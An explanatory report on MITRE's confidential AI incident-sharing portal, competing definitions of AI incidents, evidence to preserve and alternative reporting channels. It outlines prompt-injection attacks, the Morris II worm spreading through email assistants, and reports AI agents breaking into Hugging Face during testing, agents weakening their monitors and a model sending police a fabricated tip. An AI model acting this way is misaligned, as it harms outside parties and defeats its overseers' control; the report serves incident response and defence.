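# MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative: confidential reporting of attacks on AI systems

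## What the initiative is and how it came about

AI Incident Sharing lets organizations confidentially report attacks and accidents involving their AI-enabled systems to MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. MITRE launched it in September 2024. An AI-enabled system is a product or service that uses an AI model, including the software and data around the model. For example, a bank that catches someone fooling its face-recognition check can describe the incident in a web form. Under the announced scheme, MITRE then removes anything that would identify the bank and shares the rest with a vetted group of other organizations, so that other banks don't have to discover the trick themselves.

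### MITRE, the Center and the catalogues

MITRE runs several federally funded research and development centers for the US government (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, 2026). It also operates the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public register of known software flaws, for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

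The incident-sharing channel came from a different part of the organization, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. In the press release announcing the initiative, MITRE (2024) described the Center as a non-profit, privately funded research and development organization under MITRE Engenuity, MITRE's technology foundation. Its members are security teams from companies and other non-governmental bodies around the world. In slides about the project, Christina Liaghati, who leads MITRE's work on AI threats, and Jon Baker, who directs the Center, defined "threat-informed defense" as using close knowledge of how attackers work to improve defenses (Liaghati and Baker, 2024). The Center normally makes its results free to everyone, but only organizations that MITRE has admitted receive the incident reports.

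The Center needed a shared vocabulary so that people who had never worked together could understand each other's descriptions of attacks. MITRE already had one in ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of attacker behaviour against ordinary computer systems. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics, the attacker's goals (getting in, moving from machine to machine, carrying data out), and techniques, numbered entries that each describe one way of pursuing a goal. Governments, companies and makers of security products all use it, according to ExecutiveBiz's *MITRE Launches ATT&CK Advisory Council*, and the FBI cites it in its advisories.

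ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, does the same job for attacks on AI. MITRE and Microsoft launched it in 2020 (Livesay, 2023, *MITRE updates threat framework to address generative AI, large language model vulnerabilities*). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats ATLAS as the AI counterpart of ATT&CK for analysts who study attackers. Its techniques include model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns, and evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that the model will misread. ATLAS also holds mitigations and case studies, which are public accounts of single attacks broken down by technique. MITRE draws the entries partly from real attacks and partly from realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, so an entry doesn't prove that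 a criminal has used the technique.

Fully describing many attacks requires both catalogues. The *Systematic Review* sketches one in which an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions where a chatbot will retrieve it. The instructions cause the chatbot to bypass its restrictions and misuse a software tool to reach a database. ATLAS covers these steps, while ATT&CK covers the stolen passwords and the data leaving the network.

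The initiative's file format is based on STIX 2.1, a machine-readable standard for exchanging threat information as linked objects. A set of objects sent together is called a bundle. Security software can load such data without anyone retyping it, as the security vendor Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* notes about ATLAS itself. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, the Center's account of the launch, that they based incident capture on a STIX 2.1 bundle to stay in line with existing cybersecurity standards.

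### The missing forum

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford program on technology and governance held a workshop on weaknesses in AI systems. Musser, Spring and colleagues wrote up the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (April 2023). They concluded, among other things, that organizations had no specialized, trusted forum for sharing information about AI incidents on a protected basis.

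Musser and colleagues argued that nobody knew how large the threat was, because most knowledge of AI vulnerabilities came from academic work, cybersecurity companies and firms testing their own systems. Nobody kept a systematic record of which models and datasets were in use and what weaknesses they had, so nobody could tell how widely a known weakness had spread. Some attacks on AI also leave traces that only someone with machine-learning training would recognize, and many security teams have no such person. The researchers suspected that these teams may also lack the incentive to look.

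Even teams that caught an attack rarely told anyone, whether peer companies, suppliers, users or the government. Several workshop participants from industry and government said that regular exchanges would help them, but that the networks did not exist and bureaucratic, policy and cultural barriers hindered them. Liaghati later described one such barrier, telling IT Brew that anonymized sharing would spare companies worry about their reputations (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024).

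The AI Incident Database, an open collection compiled from public reports, already existed, but Musser and colleagues thought it was unsuitable for this purpose. It mostly records failures and misuse, whereas they were concerned with deliberate manipulation. Because it relies on public reports, a company also can't use it to warn its peers confidentially. Musser and colleagues expected that, without some other arrangement, the problem would stay mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had exploited it.

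Workshop participants did not want a separate bureaucracy for AI. They thought existing processes for handling software flaws, including CVE, were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities. But developers can't always patch a model. Retraining is expensive, can make the model worse at its normal tasks, and sometimes isn't feasible, so owners may keep running a system with a known weakness. A list of flaws awaiting fixes is then less useful than it is for ordinary software, and information about what attackers are doing is more useful.

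The evidence for this comes from workshop participants, not from a survey, and it includes no estimate of how many incidents went unshared, which would be hard to make when incidents aren't shared. Liaghati was one of the co-authors, as was Mikel Rodriguez, who directed MITRE's AI and autonomy center at the time of the workshop. Some of the people who identified the gap therefore belonged to MITRE, which went on to fill it. The participation of people from other organizations makes the diagnosis credible, but it doesn't show how many companies would use a forum once it existed.

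### From informal sharing to a website

In October 2024, MITRE said the initiative built on two years of collaboration on incident sharing in the wider ATLAS community. That collaboration would have begun in about autumn 2022, a few months after the workshop and before Musser and colleagues published their finding that no such network existed. The early exchanges may have been too small or too informal to count as a network, but MITRE has given no figures for them.

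MITRE's publications from that period give little detail. In a fact sheet of 30 November, MITRE (2023) called itself well placed to create mechanisms for secure incident reporting, which suggests they had yet to be built. It also claimed a history of protected or anonymized reporting within its community. The one incident the fact sheet describes is an attack on a facial recognition system that cost a foreign tax authority over $77 million. Two people in China had rigged a cheap phone to play fake video of other people's faces to the system. Someone submitted that attack to ATLAS as a case study, so it is evidence of public reporting, not confidential reporting.

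The formal project began on 11 June 2024, when the Center launched Secure AI. *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (Sundar, 2024) lists the project's aims. The first was to expand ATLAS through "incident sharing metrics and mechanisms". The others were new case studies, new mitigations, and keeping ATLAS aligned with ATT&CK. The first version of the incident-sharing website went live in September, according to Colter and colleagues, and MITRE made its public announcement on 2 October.

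Less than a month earlier, IT Brew reported, a House committee had approved a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology add AI vulnerabilities to its national database and study the need for voluntary incident reporting. Liaghati welcomed the bill and said there was room for several efforts. She told IT Brew she wanted data on real attacks to be shared beyond the individual organizations that had seen them, so that others could decide which risks to deal with first. MITRE had kept the number of required fields on the form low to make reporting easier.

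The site was still unfinished at that point. MITRE had shown that it could take in a report, but the analysis at scale that it had promised was still only planned. In slides from after the launch, Liaghati and Baker asked organizations to beta test the submission system and to say what kind of data they would want back. They labelled their picture of a dashboard for viewing trends "notional".

On 9 May 2025, Sundar (2025) set out the next year's program in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*. One of its four parts was to "Expedite AI Incident Sharing", which meant characterizing attacks and failures and sharing anonymized information about them. Sundar did not say how many reports had arrived since September or how long MITRE took to pass one on, so it is unclear what needed to be faster.

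At least one trade article, Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* (2025), gives a later launch date of April 2025. The site was in beta at the end of 2024, so it could have left beta and relaunched that spring. But Sundar's program, published within weeks of the supposed launch, attributes the initiative's launch to the 2024 program and mentions no new version. IT Brew had also interviewed Liaghati about the site in October 2024. Unless MITRE documents a relaunch, September 2024 is the date to use.

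In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced on 6 May that the phase Sundar had planned had ended with the April updates to ATLAS. They said the Center had decided to make Secure AI a lasting effort, and some of the work would continue under the name Secure AI 2026. Their list of achievements covers additions to ATLAS, easier ways to propose public entries, and a faster procedure for analyzing major AI security events. It omits the incident-sharing portal, although incident sharing had been first among the project's aims two years earlier. They did not announce that the portal had closed, but the omission is odd if the portal was doing well.

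### Who may report and who may read

In October 2024, MITRE announced that anyone can submit an incident through the public site, and that MITRE will then consider the submitter's organization for membership in the trusted community that receives the data. Liaghati and Baker added that reports are submitted under a data sharing agreement and stored in a protected database.

MITRE promised only to "consider" organizations that submit incidents for membership, although IT Brew wrote that they submit incidents "in exchange for membership". An organization must submit its report before knowing whether it will get anything in return, and the announcement gives no admission criteria or deadline for a decision. MITRE also didn't say whether an organization with no incident to report can join another way. The rule was presumably meant to encourage reporting, but these gaps weaken that incentive for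 companies that mainly want to read others' reports.

It also helps to keep three roles apart:

- A **research participant** takes part in the Secure AI project by contributing money or expertise. MITRE named sixteen in October 2024, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among them, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v1.0* page lists funding participants separately from non-profit ones.
- A **submitter** is anyone who sends MITRE an incident report. No membership or payment is necessary.
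- A **data receiver** is an organization that MITRE has admitted to the trusted community, and it gets the anonymized reports.

An organization can hold all three roles, but holding one does not show that it holds another. The Center treated money and data as separate contributions. In July 2024, Sundar invited companies to bring expertise and funding, then separately asked for "data contributors" with incidents to share.

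Journalists have tended not to distinguish clearly between the initiative's collaborators, those who submit reports and those who receive them. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Announces AI Incident Sharing Project* says "trusted contributors" both receive and share data. Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* mentions the collaboration with more than 15 companies right beside its statement that trusted contributors receive the data, so a reader could easily take the companies for the contributors. The confusion starts with MITRE's press release, which calls the people who receive the reports "trusted contributors" in one paragraph and "data receivers" in the next. None of this shows that Microsoft, or any other named participant, has reported an incident or reads the reports of others, and MITRE has announced neither.

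### Whether the portal still operates

The latest dated evidence that MITRE's submission form was working is from 20 July 2025, about ten months after the launch. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which includes an audit of organizations' forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents, lists the form with that access date. This doesn't show whether anyone at MITRE was processing submissions.

In October 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI* page still invited data contributors to share "incident metrics and insights", but it did not give the portal's address, which the 2024 press release had included. No public source shows that the portal was operating after July 2025 or that it has closed. The October 2024 admission rule is the latest on record, since neither Sundar's 2025 program nor Cunningham and Dotter's 2026 report changes it. An organization with something to report should probably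 write to the Center before relying on the form.

Others still described the forum as missing in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes privacy-preserving ways to share incidents among its suggested projects. In August the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, wrote that there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI operational failures in confidence, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reported. The foundation was promoting a new exchange, so it had a reason to stress the gap. Its claim is also only about broad adoption, and would be true whether MITRE's portal was inactive or running with few users.

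## Deciding whether an event counts as an AI incident

Before an organization can report an AI incident, it has to decide that one occurred. Suppose a bank's chatbot shows a customer someone else's balance. The cause could be an attack, a bug in the surrounding software or a mistake by the model, and published definitions of an AI incident differ on which of these count.

### Broad and narrow definitions

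MITRE's October 2024 announcement covered both attacks and accidents. In their slides, Liaghati and Baker also invited reports of successful red-team exercises and set no minimum level of damage. They describe one such exercise, Morris II, an email worm for AI assistants. When an assistant searches a mailbox for context, it picks up instructions from an email. It then leaks personal data and copies the instructions into its automatic replies, which carry them to other assistants. MITRE would want a report of such a demonstration even if no criminal had ever tried the attack.

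Liaghati and Baker presented incident sharing as part of a talk on the security of AI-enabled systems, which they treat as a separate field from attackers' use of AI.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) proposed a much narrower definition in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. An "AI security incident" must affect an AI system's confidentiality (information reaches someone who shouldn't have it), integrity (the system's data or outputs become inaccurate or incomplete) or availability (authorized users can't use it). The event must also lead to harm, meaning injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. ETSI, a European standards body, chose the proposal in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information, so the definition may spread.

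The definition doesn't mention an attacker, but Bieringer and colleagues write elsewhere that security incidents, unlike ethical failures of AI, involve one. They want each report to record evidence of malicious intent to confirm that the event qualifies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a third approach, with two categories. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented them at a NIST workshop in May 2026:

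- An AI cybersecurity incident "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of systems that depend on it, or of information stored on them. The wording comes from a CISA playbook, and it doesn't require harm.
- An AI-induced incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. It doesn't require an attacker.

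Like MITRE, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, uses "AI incident" for both attacks and accidents. The term covers data poisoning and planted backdoors as well as user error and drifting data.

### Incidents and vulnerabilities

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Bieringer and colleagues give vulnerabilities and incidents separate, linked records, because one weakness can cause several incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses.

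The ShadowRay attack campaign exploited a flaw in Ray, software for running AI workloads, whose default settings let outsiders submit jobs without authorization. Liaghati and Baker put the estimated damage at over $1 billion by March 2024. The flaw has one CVE number, but each organization attacked through it has its own incident, with its own date and stolen data. Every incident record can link to the same vulnerability.

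The Morris II worm depends on more than one weakness. The email assistant it targets follows instructions in incoming mail and sends replies without anyone's approval. Requiring approval would hinder the worm, but the assistant would still follow the instructions.

Vulnerability records let an organization see that ten incidents stem from one flaw, and they let a company report a flaw it found before any attacker did. Incident records are needed to tell which weaknesses attackers actually use. Keeping the two separate matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because owners sometimes keep running a model they can't repair, and incidents can go on accumulating against the same weakness.

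An attacker may exploit a weakness in only one of several models that have it. Bieringer and colleagues therefore suggest letting an incident record override the general description of the vulnerability.

### Four test cases

The answers below are inferences from the wording of each definition.

| Event | MITRE's channel | Bieringer and colleagues | Raunak and Cihon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection leaks customer data | Yes, as an attack | Yes, if it causes a listed harm and the system is not an AI agent | Yes, as an AI cybersecurity incident |
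| A chatbot errs without an attacker | Yes, as an accident | Probably not | Yes, as an AI-induced incident, if the harm is in scope |
| A filter blocks an injection attempt | Unclear | No | Only if the attempt put the system in imminent jeopardy |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Unclear, and may depend on who reports | No | Yes, as an AI-induced incident |

The leak is the easiest case. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to treat text as instructions, in this case to reveal customer records. The leak breaches confidentiality, and a leak of personal data will often break a privacy law, which would satisfy the harm requirement. But Bieringer and colleagues exclude AI agents and systems with several AI components, although they are working on an extension. An assistant that looks up accounts and sends emails on its own would fall outside their scope even if it leaked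 the same records.

For the second case, suppose an airline's chatbot quotes the wrong fare and a customer loses money. MITRE's wording covers this as an accident. Read literally, the definition by Bieringer and colleagues might cover it too, since they define integrity as accuracy and completeness and the customer has suffered a loss. But their question about intent suggests that it wouldn't count. In their example of an event without intent, a user who doesn't know that a disease is missing from a system's training data gets a wrong output about it. NIST's second category fits better, but Raunak and Cihon suggest that it might cover only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety, which would exclude a wrong fare.

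CISA's definitions conflict on whether a near miss, such as a blocked injection attempt, counts as an incident. Under the playbook definition, imminent jeopardy is enough. SecurityWeek reported that CISA used similar wording for a 2024 exercise but added that the incident must disrupt the system's behavior and require intervention. An attempt that a filter stopped automatically would not meet that definition. In its announcement, MITRE includes attacks without saying that they must succeed, but it specifically asks red teams for successful exercises.

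Counting every blocked attempt as an incident would probably overwhelm a team that runs a public chatbot. The team could reasonably log every attempt and treat one as reportable if it was new or got past at least one defense. A blocked attempt may also expose a vulnerability worth recording, for example if the model would have followed the attacker's instructions had the filter missed them.

### When the AI is the attacker

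In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most definitions of an AI incident assume that AI is the victim, and Bieringer and colleagues explicitly exclude offensive uses of AI. In his talk at the May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) listed three roles that AI can play: victim, deceiver (for example, writing more convincing phishing messages) and force-multiplier, which includes running an attack campaign on its own. He marked the victim role as inside the definition shared with CISA and the deceiver role as outside it, and left the force-multiplier role unmarked.

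Under MITRE's rules, whether an event counts as an AI incident may depend on who reports it. Hugging Face was attacked, but Liaghati and Baker treat attackers' use of AI as a separate field, and it isn't clear that the systems Hugging Face lost control of would count as AI-enabled. OpenAI has a stronger case for using the channel because its own AI-enabled system failed to stay within the test. That would be an accident, though an unusual one compared with a faulty chatbot.

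In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA addressed the gap in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, so one event can be both. On this reading, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident, which describes the event better than the earlier definitions do.

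It can also be hard to tell whether an event belongs in the new category, control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA count actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. Deleting a database is therefore a control incident if the agent does it unprompted, but not primarily one if the agent does it after reading a malicious web page. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reduces the distinction to whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, which a team may need a full investigation to determine.

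A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies have left out the victims. He counts roughly 30 accounts that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time, yet the guidance is mainly for organizations that do. He is right about the audience, although under the practices developers should also coordinate with affected parties and set up channels to receive their reports. Victims can still use the ordinary definition of a cybersecurity incident, but they lack guidance written for them on attacks by somebody else's agent.

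### Why many incidents go unrecognized

None of these definitions can be applied until somebody notices the event. In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. According to NIST's announcement of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Its findings are participants' views, so they explain how incidents go unnoticed but don't measure how many do.

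According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the findings, ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behavior and unauthorized actions by agents. In the customer-data leak, for example, the chatbot has permission to query the customer database, so its query looks normal, and the reply travels over the usual connection to someone who is properly logged in. The leak is visible only in the conversation itself, which conventional security tools don't read.

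Slow changes are even harder to recognize as incidents. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the workshop's collection of abstracts, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warned of "silent drift" in model behavior that may not trigger conventional alerts. For example, if a model goes from refusing one suspicious request in ten to refusing one in thirty, it still produces fluent answers without crashing. In his slides, Saul (2026) advised teams to document beforehand how each system degrades, what drift looks like and where a compromise could hide behind "normal" behavior. Teams need this baseline to compare with the model's current answers.

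Even a team that wants to look for attacks has no straightforward way to do so. Bieringer and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to monitor AI systems to catch the most attacks with limited resources. In March 2026, after three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

AI developers also miss incidents. Anthropic said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. A customer who rents a model through an interface is unlikely to notice such a message sooner than the model's developer would.

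Even after someone notices a strange output, the team may not be able to reproduce it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. According to ExecutiveGov, the report lists this among the obstacles to forensic work. The model, its instructions or the documents it searches may also have changed since. An engineer who reruns a customer's question and gets a harmless answer can easily close the ticket as a one-off error.

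This uncertainty is a practical reason for MITRE's broad scope. A team that can't yet tell an attack from a malfunction can still truthfully report that its system failed, whereas Bieringer and colleagues ask for evidence of intent that the team may never get. But the broad scope also makes the collection more mixed, because some "accidents" are really undetected attacks. NIST may separate the two in its revised incident guidance. MeriTalk reported that NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents and a possible second part for misuse and malfunction, but NIST has set no deadlines.

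### Evidence to save first

Teams should save the evidence before they settle the classification, since some of it disappears within days or as soon as someone fixes the problem. They also need to have turned on the right logs beforehand. In the workshop abstracts collected by NIST, James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as often unlogged, and Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, another security company, warned that investigations collapse unless an organization has already captured what it needs to reproduce an event. At a minimum, a team should keep:

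- The exact model version. A supplier may update a model without changing the product's name, and Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that works on version 1.3 of a model but not on 1.2 or 1.4.
- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the operator gives the model. Engineers may rewrite it as part of the fix, so the team needs the wording from the time of the incident.
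- The inputs and outputs, complete and in order. An attacker can spread an instruction over several messages, and the last one alone may look innocent.
- The tool calls, including what the system asked each tool to do, which permissions it used and what came back.
- Any outside content that the system read, such as web pages and files. A column in SC Media by two founders of the company AIUC points out that a malicious page may change or vanish, leaving investigators unable to reconstruct what the agent saw. A saved link is not enough.

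The same column recommends recording whether earlier tests had flagged the behavior, whether monitoring caught it, and what people did about any warning. If an agent was involved, the team should also collect logs from the systems it acted on. The TechRadar column notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and advises checking an agent's account of its actions.

If a company rents its model, the model provider or cloud host may control the technical records. Workshop participants wanted contracts to guarantee access to them, ExecutiveGov reported. Participants also saw a conflict between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk. After a leak of customer data, for example, the most useful log is likely to contain a second copy of that data, so the team has to restrict access to the log from the start.

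## Choosing where to report: MITRE's portal, public databases and other exchanges

Once a team has saved its evidence and concluded that an incident took place, it has to decide whom to tell. MITRE's portal is one option. *FLARE-AI* surveys twelve reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. The systems differ in what they accept, how much information they require and whom they inform, and recipients rarely pass a report on to everyone it affects. Where the team reports therefore largely determines who can learn from the incident.

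### Public databases

MITRE's portal has four main public alternatives. The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups news articles and other published accounts of the same event into one incident. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, and also works from news coverage. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) catalogues weaknesses as well as harmful events. The AI Risk Database takes submissions about AI security from registered users.

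Bieringer and colleagues counted the entries in all four in July 2026. A newer figure for AIID comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which reclassifies AIID's incidents by risk and severity and had covered 1,600 of them by November.

| Collection | Who supplies entries | Who checks them | Share about security | Is the victim named? | Who can read it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
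| MITRE's portal | Anyone, though MITRE mainly wants first-hand reports | MITRE, by a procedure it has not published | Not published | Not to recipients, under the announced scheme | Organizations that MITRE admits | Not published |
| AIID | The public and experts, from published accounts | Editors at the Responsible AI Collaborative | Mixed, no reliable figure | Often, if the coverage names it | Anyone | 1,600 incidents (November 2026) |
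| OECD AIM | A news-monitoring platform | Unclear | Mixed, no reliable figure | Often, if the coverage names it | Anyone | Over 16,600 entries (July 2026) |
| AVID | Users, plus research papers and news | Unclear | Mixed with ethics and performance | Sometimes, but a flaw may have no victim yet | Anyone | Over 1,500 entries (July 2026) |
| AI Risk Database | Registered users | Unclear | All of it, as Bieringer and colleagues classify it | Unclear | Anyone | Over 2,000 entries (July 2026) |

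It's tempting to read the last column as a ranking, with the OECD far ahead. But the numbers count different things.

The OECD's AIM records both incidents, in which an AI system did harm, and hazards, which could have led to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports spring figures of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for AIM, and 1,460 incidents for AIID. AIM is therefore about ten times as large as AIID if hazards are counted, but about six times as large if only incidents are.

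Even that comparison isn't fair, because AIID defines "incident" more broadly. Its definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), covers "an alleged harm or near harm event", so AIID counts as incidents some events that AIM would file as hazards. The two databases also divide up events differently. AIM starts from a news platform's clusters of articles, and some of its entries cover a series of events, such as a wave of similar scams. AIID's editors sometimes also combine related events when the press treats them as one.

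Incidents are also easily confused with reports about them. In March 2026 AIID held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. McGregor, who heads the organization that runs AIID, counted reports in the title of his talk at NIST's May workshop, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Comparing that figure with AVID's 1,500 would mean comparing mostly news articles with mostly flaws, each of which may have caused many incidents or none.

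The MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents are also the same incidents as AIID's, so adding the two together would count every event twice.

AIID's growth during 2026 is weak evidence of how fast incidents are increasing. An event enters the database only if there is a published account of it, someone submits it and an editor reviews it. More press interest in AI would therefore raise the count even if nothing else changed. If MITRE published a total, it would not be comparable with AIID's, because MITRE accepts accidents and successful red-team exercises that the press never covered.

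The share of entries about security is just as hard to determine. AIID has many labels, but *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) points out that its notion of security is broader than the usual confidentiality, integrity and availability, and includes discrimination and misinformation. A percentage calculated from such labels would be far higher than the share of events that a security team would recognize as attacks on an AI system.

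### What a confidential channel adds and what it costs

The great advantage of a public database is that anyone can check it. A reader who doubts an AIID entry can open the articles behind it, and a researcher can download the whole database. Seven of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared let users export data directly, and four link to CVE numbers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, for example, linked 320 AIID incidents to 47 AI vendors to see whether the problems that vendors invite outsiders to report are the ones that occur. Nobody outside MITRE's trusted community could attempt such a study with reports from its portal.

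The disadvantage is that these databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. If an engineer quietly fixes a leak in a bank's chatbot and no customer goes to the press, the incident will never appear in AIID or AIM. Even for public incidents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the databases' information as mostly high-level. That is enough to sort incidents by sector or type of harm, but rarely enough to work out why a system failed, since news reports are unlikely to include details such as the system prompt.

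This problem is worse with agents, because one tool call out of hundreds may have caused the failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a registry for such failures, compares how existing collections record the way a failure happened. AIID has optional fields for autonomy and causes, but AIM and the MIT tracker have no explicit fields for either.

The gaps are also systematic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that voluntary reporting introduces sampling bias, and that it has only spot-checked the language-model pipeline that classifies the incidents. Attacks that happen out of public view are probably the worst covered. A deepfake of a politician is newsworthy, but a company that discovers someone has been copying its model through the public interface has good reason not to disclose it.

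A confidential channel could fill this gap. A little evidence suggests that people will describe unpublished incidents if they don't have to give their names. One of the nine collections in Bieringer and colleagues' comparison, an academic one, draws on anonymous reports and has 32 entries. These show that such incidents exist, but they are far too few to show how many companies would report them to a standing exchange.

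Confidential reporting prevents outsiders from auditing the collection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that when developers keep incident records to themselves, outsiders cannot analyze them, hold the developer accountable or use them to inform the public. MITRE's scheme is less closed, since other organizations receive the reports. But a researcher, journalist or customer still couldn't tell how large the collection was, whether one industry dominated it, or whether a particular product appeared repeatedly. A company also can't cite a confidential report to persuade its board that a threat is real unless it belongs to the community and the sharing terms allow it.

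Reporting to MITRE is confidential, but MITRE itself knows who is reporting. *FLARE-AI* found that only three of the twelve systems it surveyed let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's vulnerability form, AIID's form and the form of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and software makers handle security flaws. MITRE's form isn't among them, so submitters have to trust MITRE with their names and rely on it to remove them.

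MITRE's form is also the longest of the twelve, with 53 fields. MITRE had aimed for few required fields, but the survey found 15, more than on any other form except CISA's. AIID requires seven and AVID six. Longer forms give the recipient more information, but a busy security team may put off filling them in.

A company can use both kinds of channel, reporting in confidence while it repairs the system and publishing an account later. The reverse order doesn't work, because the company can't make a published incident secret again.

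### Other confidential exchanges

The best established alternative to MITRE's portal is an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Members of one industry report threats to their center, which passes warnings to the other members. The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, has done this for ordinary cyberattacks for more than two decades. Reporting there is easier for a bank that already belongs, because its security team knows the people there and has already agreed to the confidentiality rules. FS-ISAC also takes part in MITRE's Secure AI project, but MITRE has not said whether the two organizations exchange incident reports.

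Sector centers are weaker where a problem crosses industries. A prompt injection that works on a bank's chatbot may work equally well on a hospital's, particularly if both run on the same rented model. A warning shared only within finance won't help the hospital. MITRE would accept reports from both and could connect them, which is the best argument for having its channel alongside the sector centers.

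The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an ISAC for AI itself, led by the Department of Homeland Security. This AI-ISAC could solve the problem of crossing sectors, because it would share information about AI security threats across critical industries such as energy and transport. But it is still only a recommendation, and it would be premature for companies to build a response plan around it until the department publishes membership terms and a place to send reports.

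The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced in March 2025 that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchange is for members, so a bank or hospital can benefit only indirectly, by reporting a problem to its model supplier and hoping that the supplier tells its competitors. The survey in *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the same weakness plausibly affects them all.

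The newest proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia set up in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Contributors from organizations including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for public comment on 4 August.

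In the same announcement, the foundation remarked on the lack of a broadly adopted framework for confidential sharing. The remark is more significant because CrowdStrike, which contributed to the draft, also participates in MITRE's Secure AI project, so it presumably knew about MITRE's portal and still saw a need for something else. But it may have wanted a different kind of exchange, and SAFE would differ from MITRE's portal in several ways.

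The main difference is obligation. MITRE invites reports, whereas SAFE's members would agree in advance to make them. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what they would have to report:

- an AI system gaining access to, or exploiting, someone else's system without authorization
- an AI system breaching confidential information
- an AI system that goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized
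- certain near misses

Members would also preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. Government agencies could attend as observers without control over the exchange. SAFE would set deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive gives 72 hours for notifying customers as an example. MITRE's announcement includes no equivalent provisions.

SAFE would also do more with the reports. The Linux Foundation wants it to review the whole system around a model, including its safeguards, monitoring and human operators, and then publish tests, detection rules and configurations that other companies can reuse. Individual reports would stay confidential, as with MITRE's portal, but outsiders could at least judge the advice based on them.

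The first rule on the list would have covered the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI had been a member of such an exchange. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are not members of the alliance. This is a serious gap, because the proposal is largely about agents that exceed their limits, and these four companies build some of the most capable agents.

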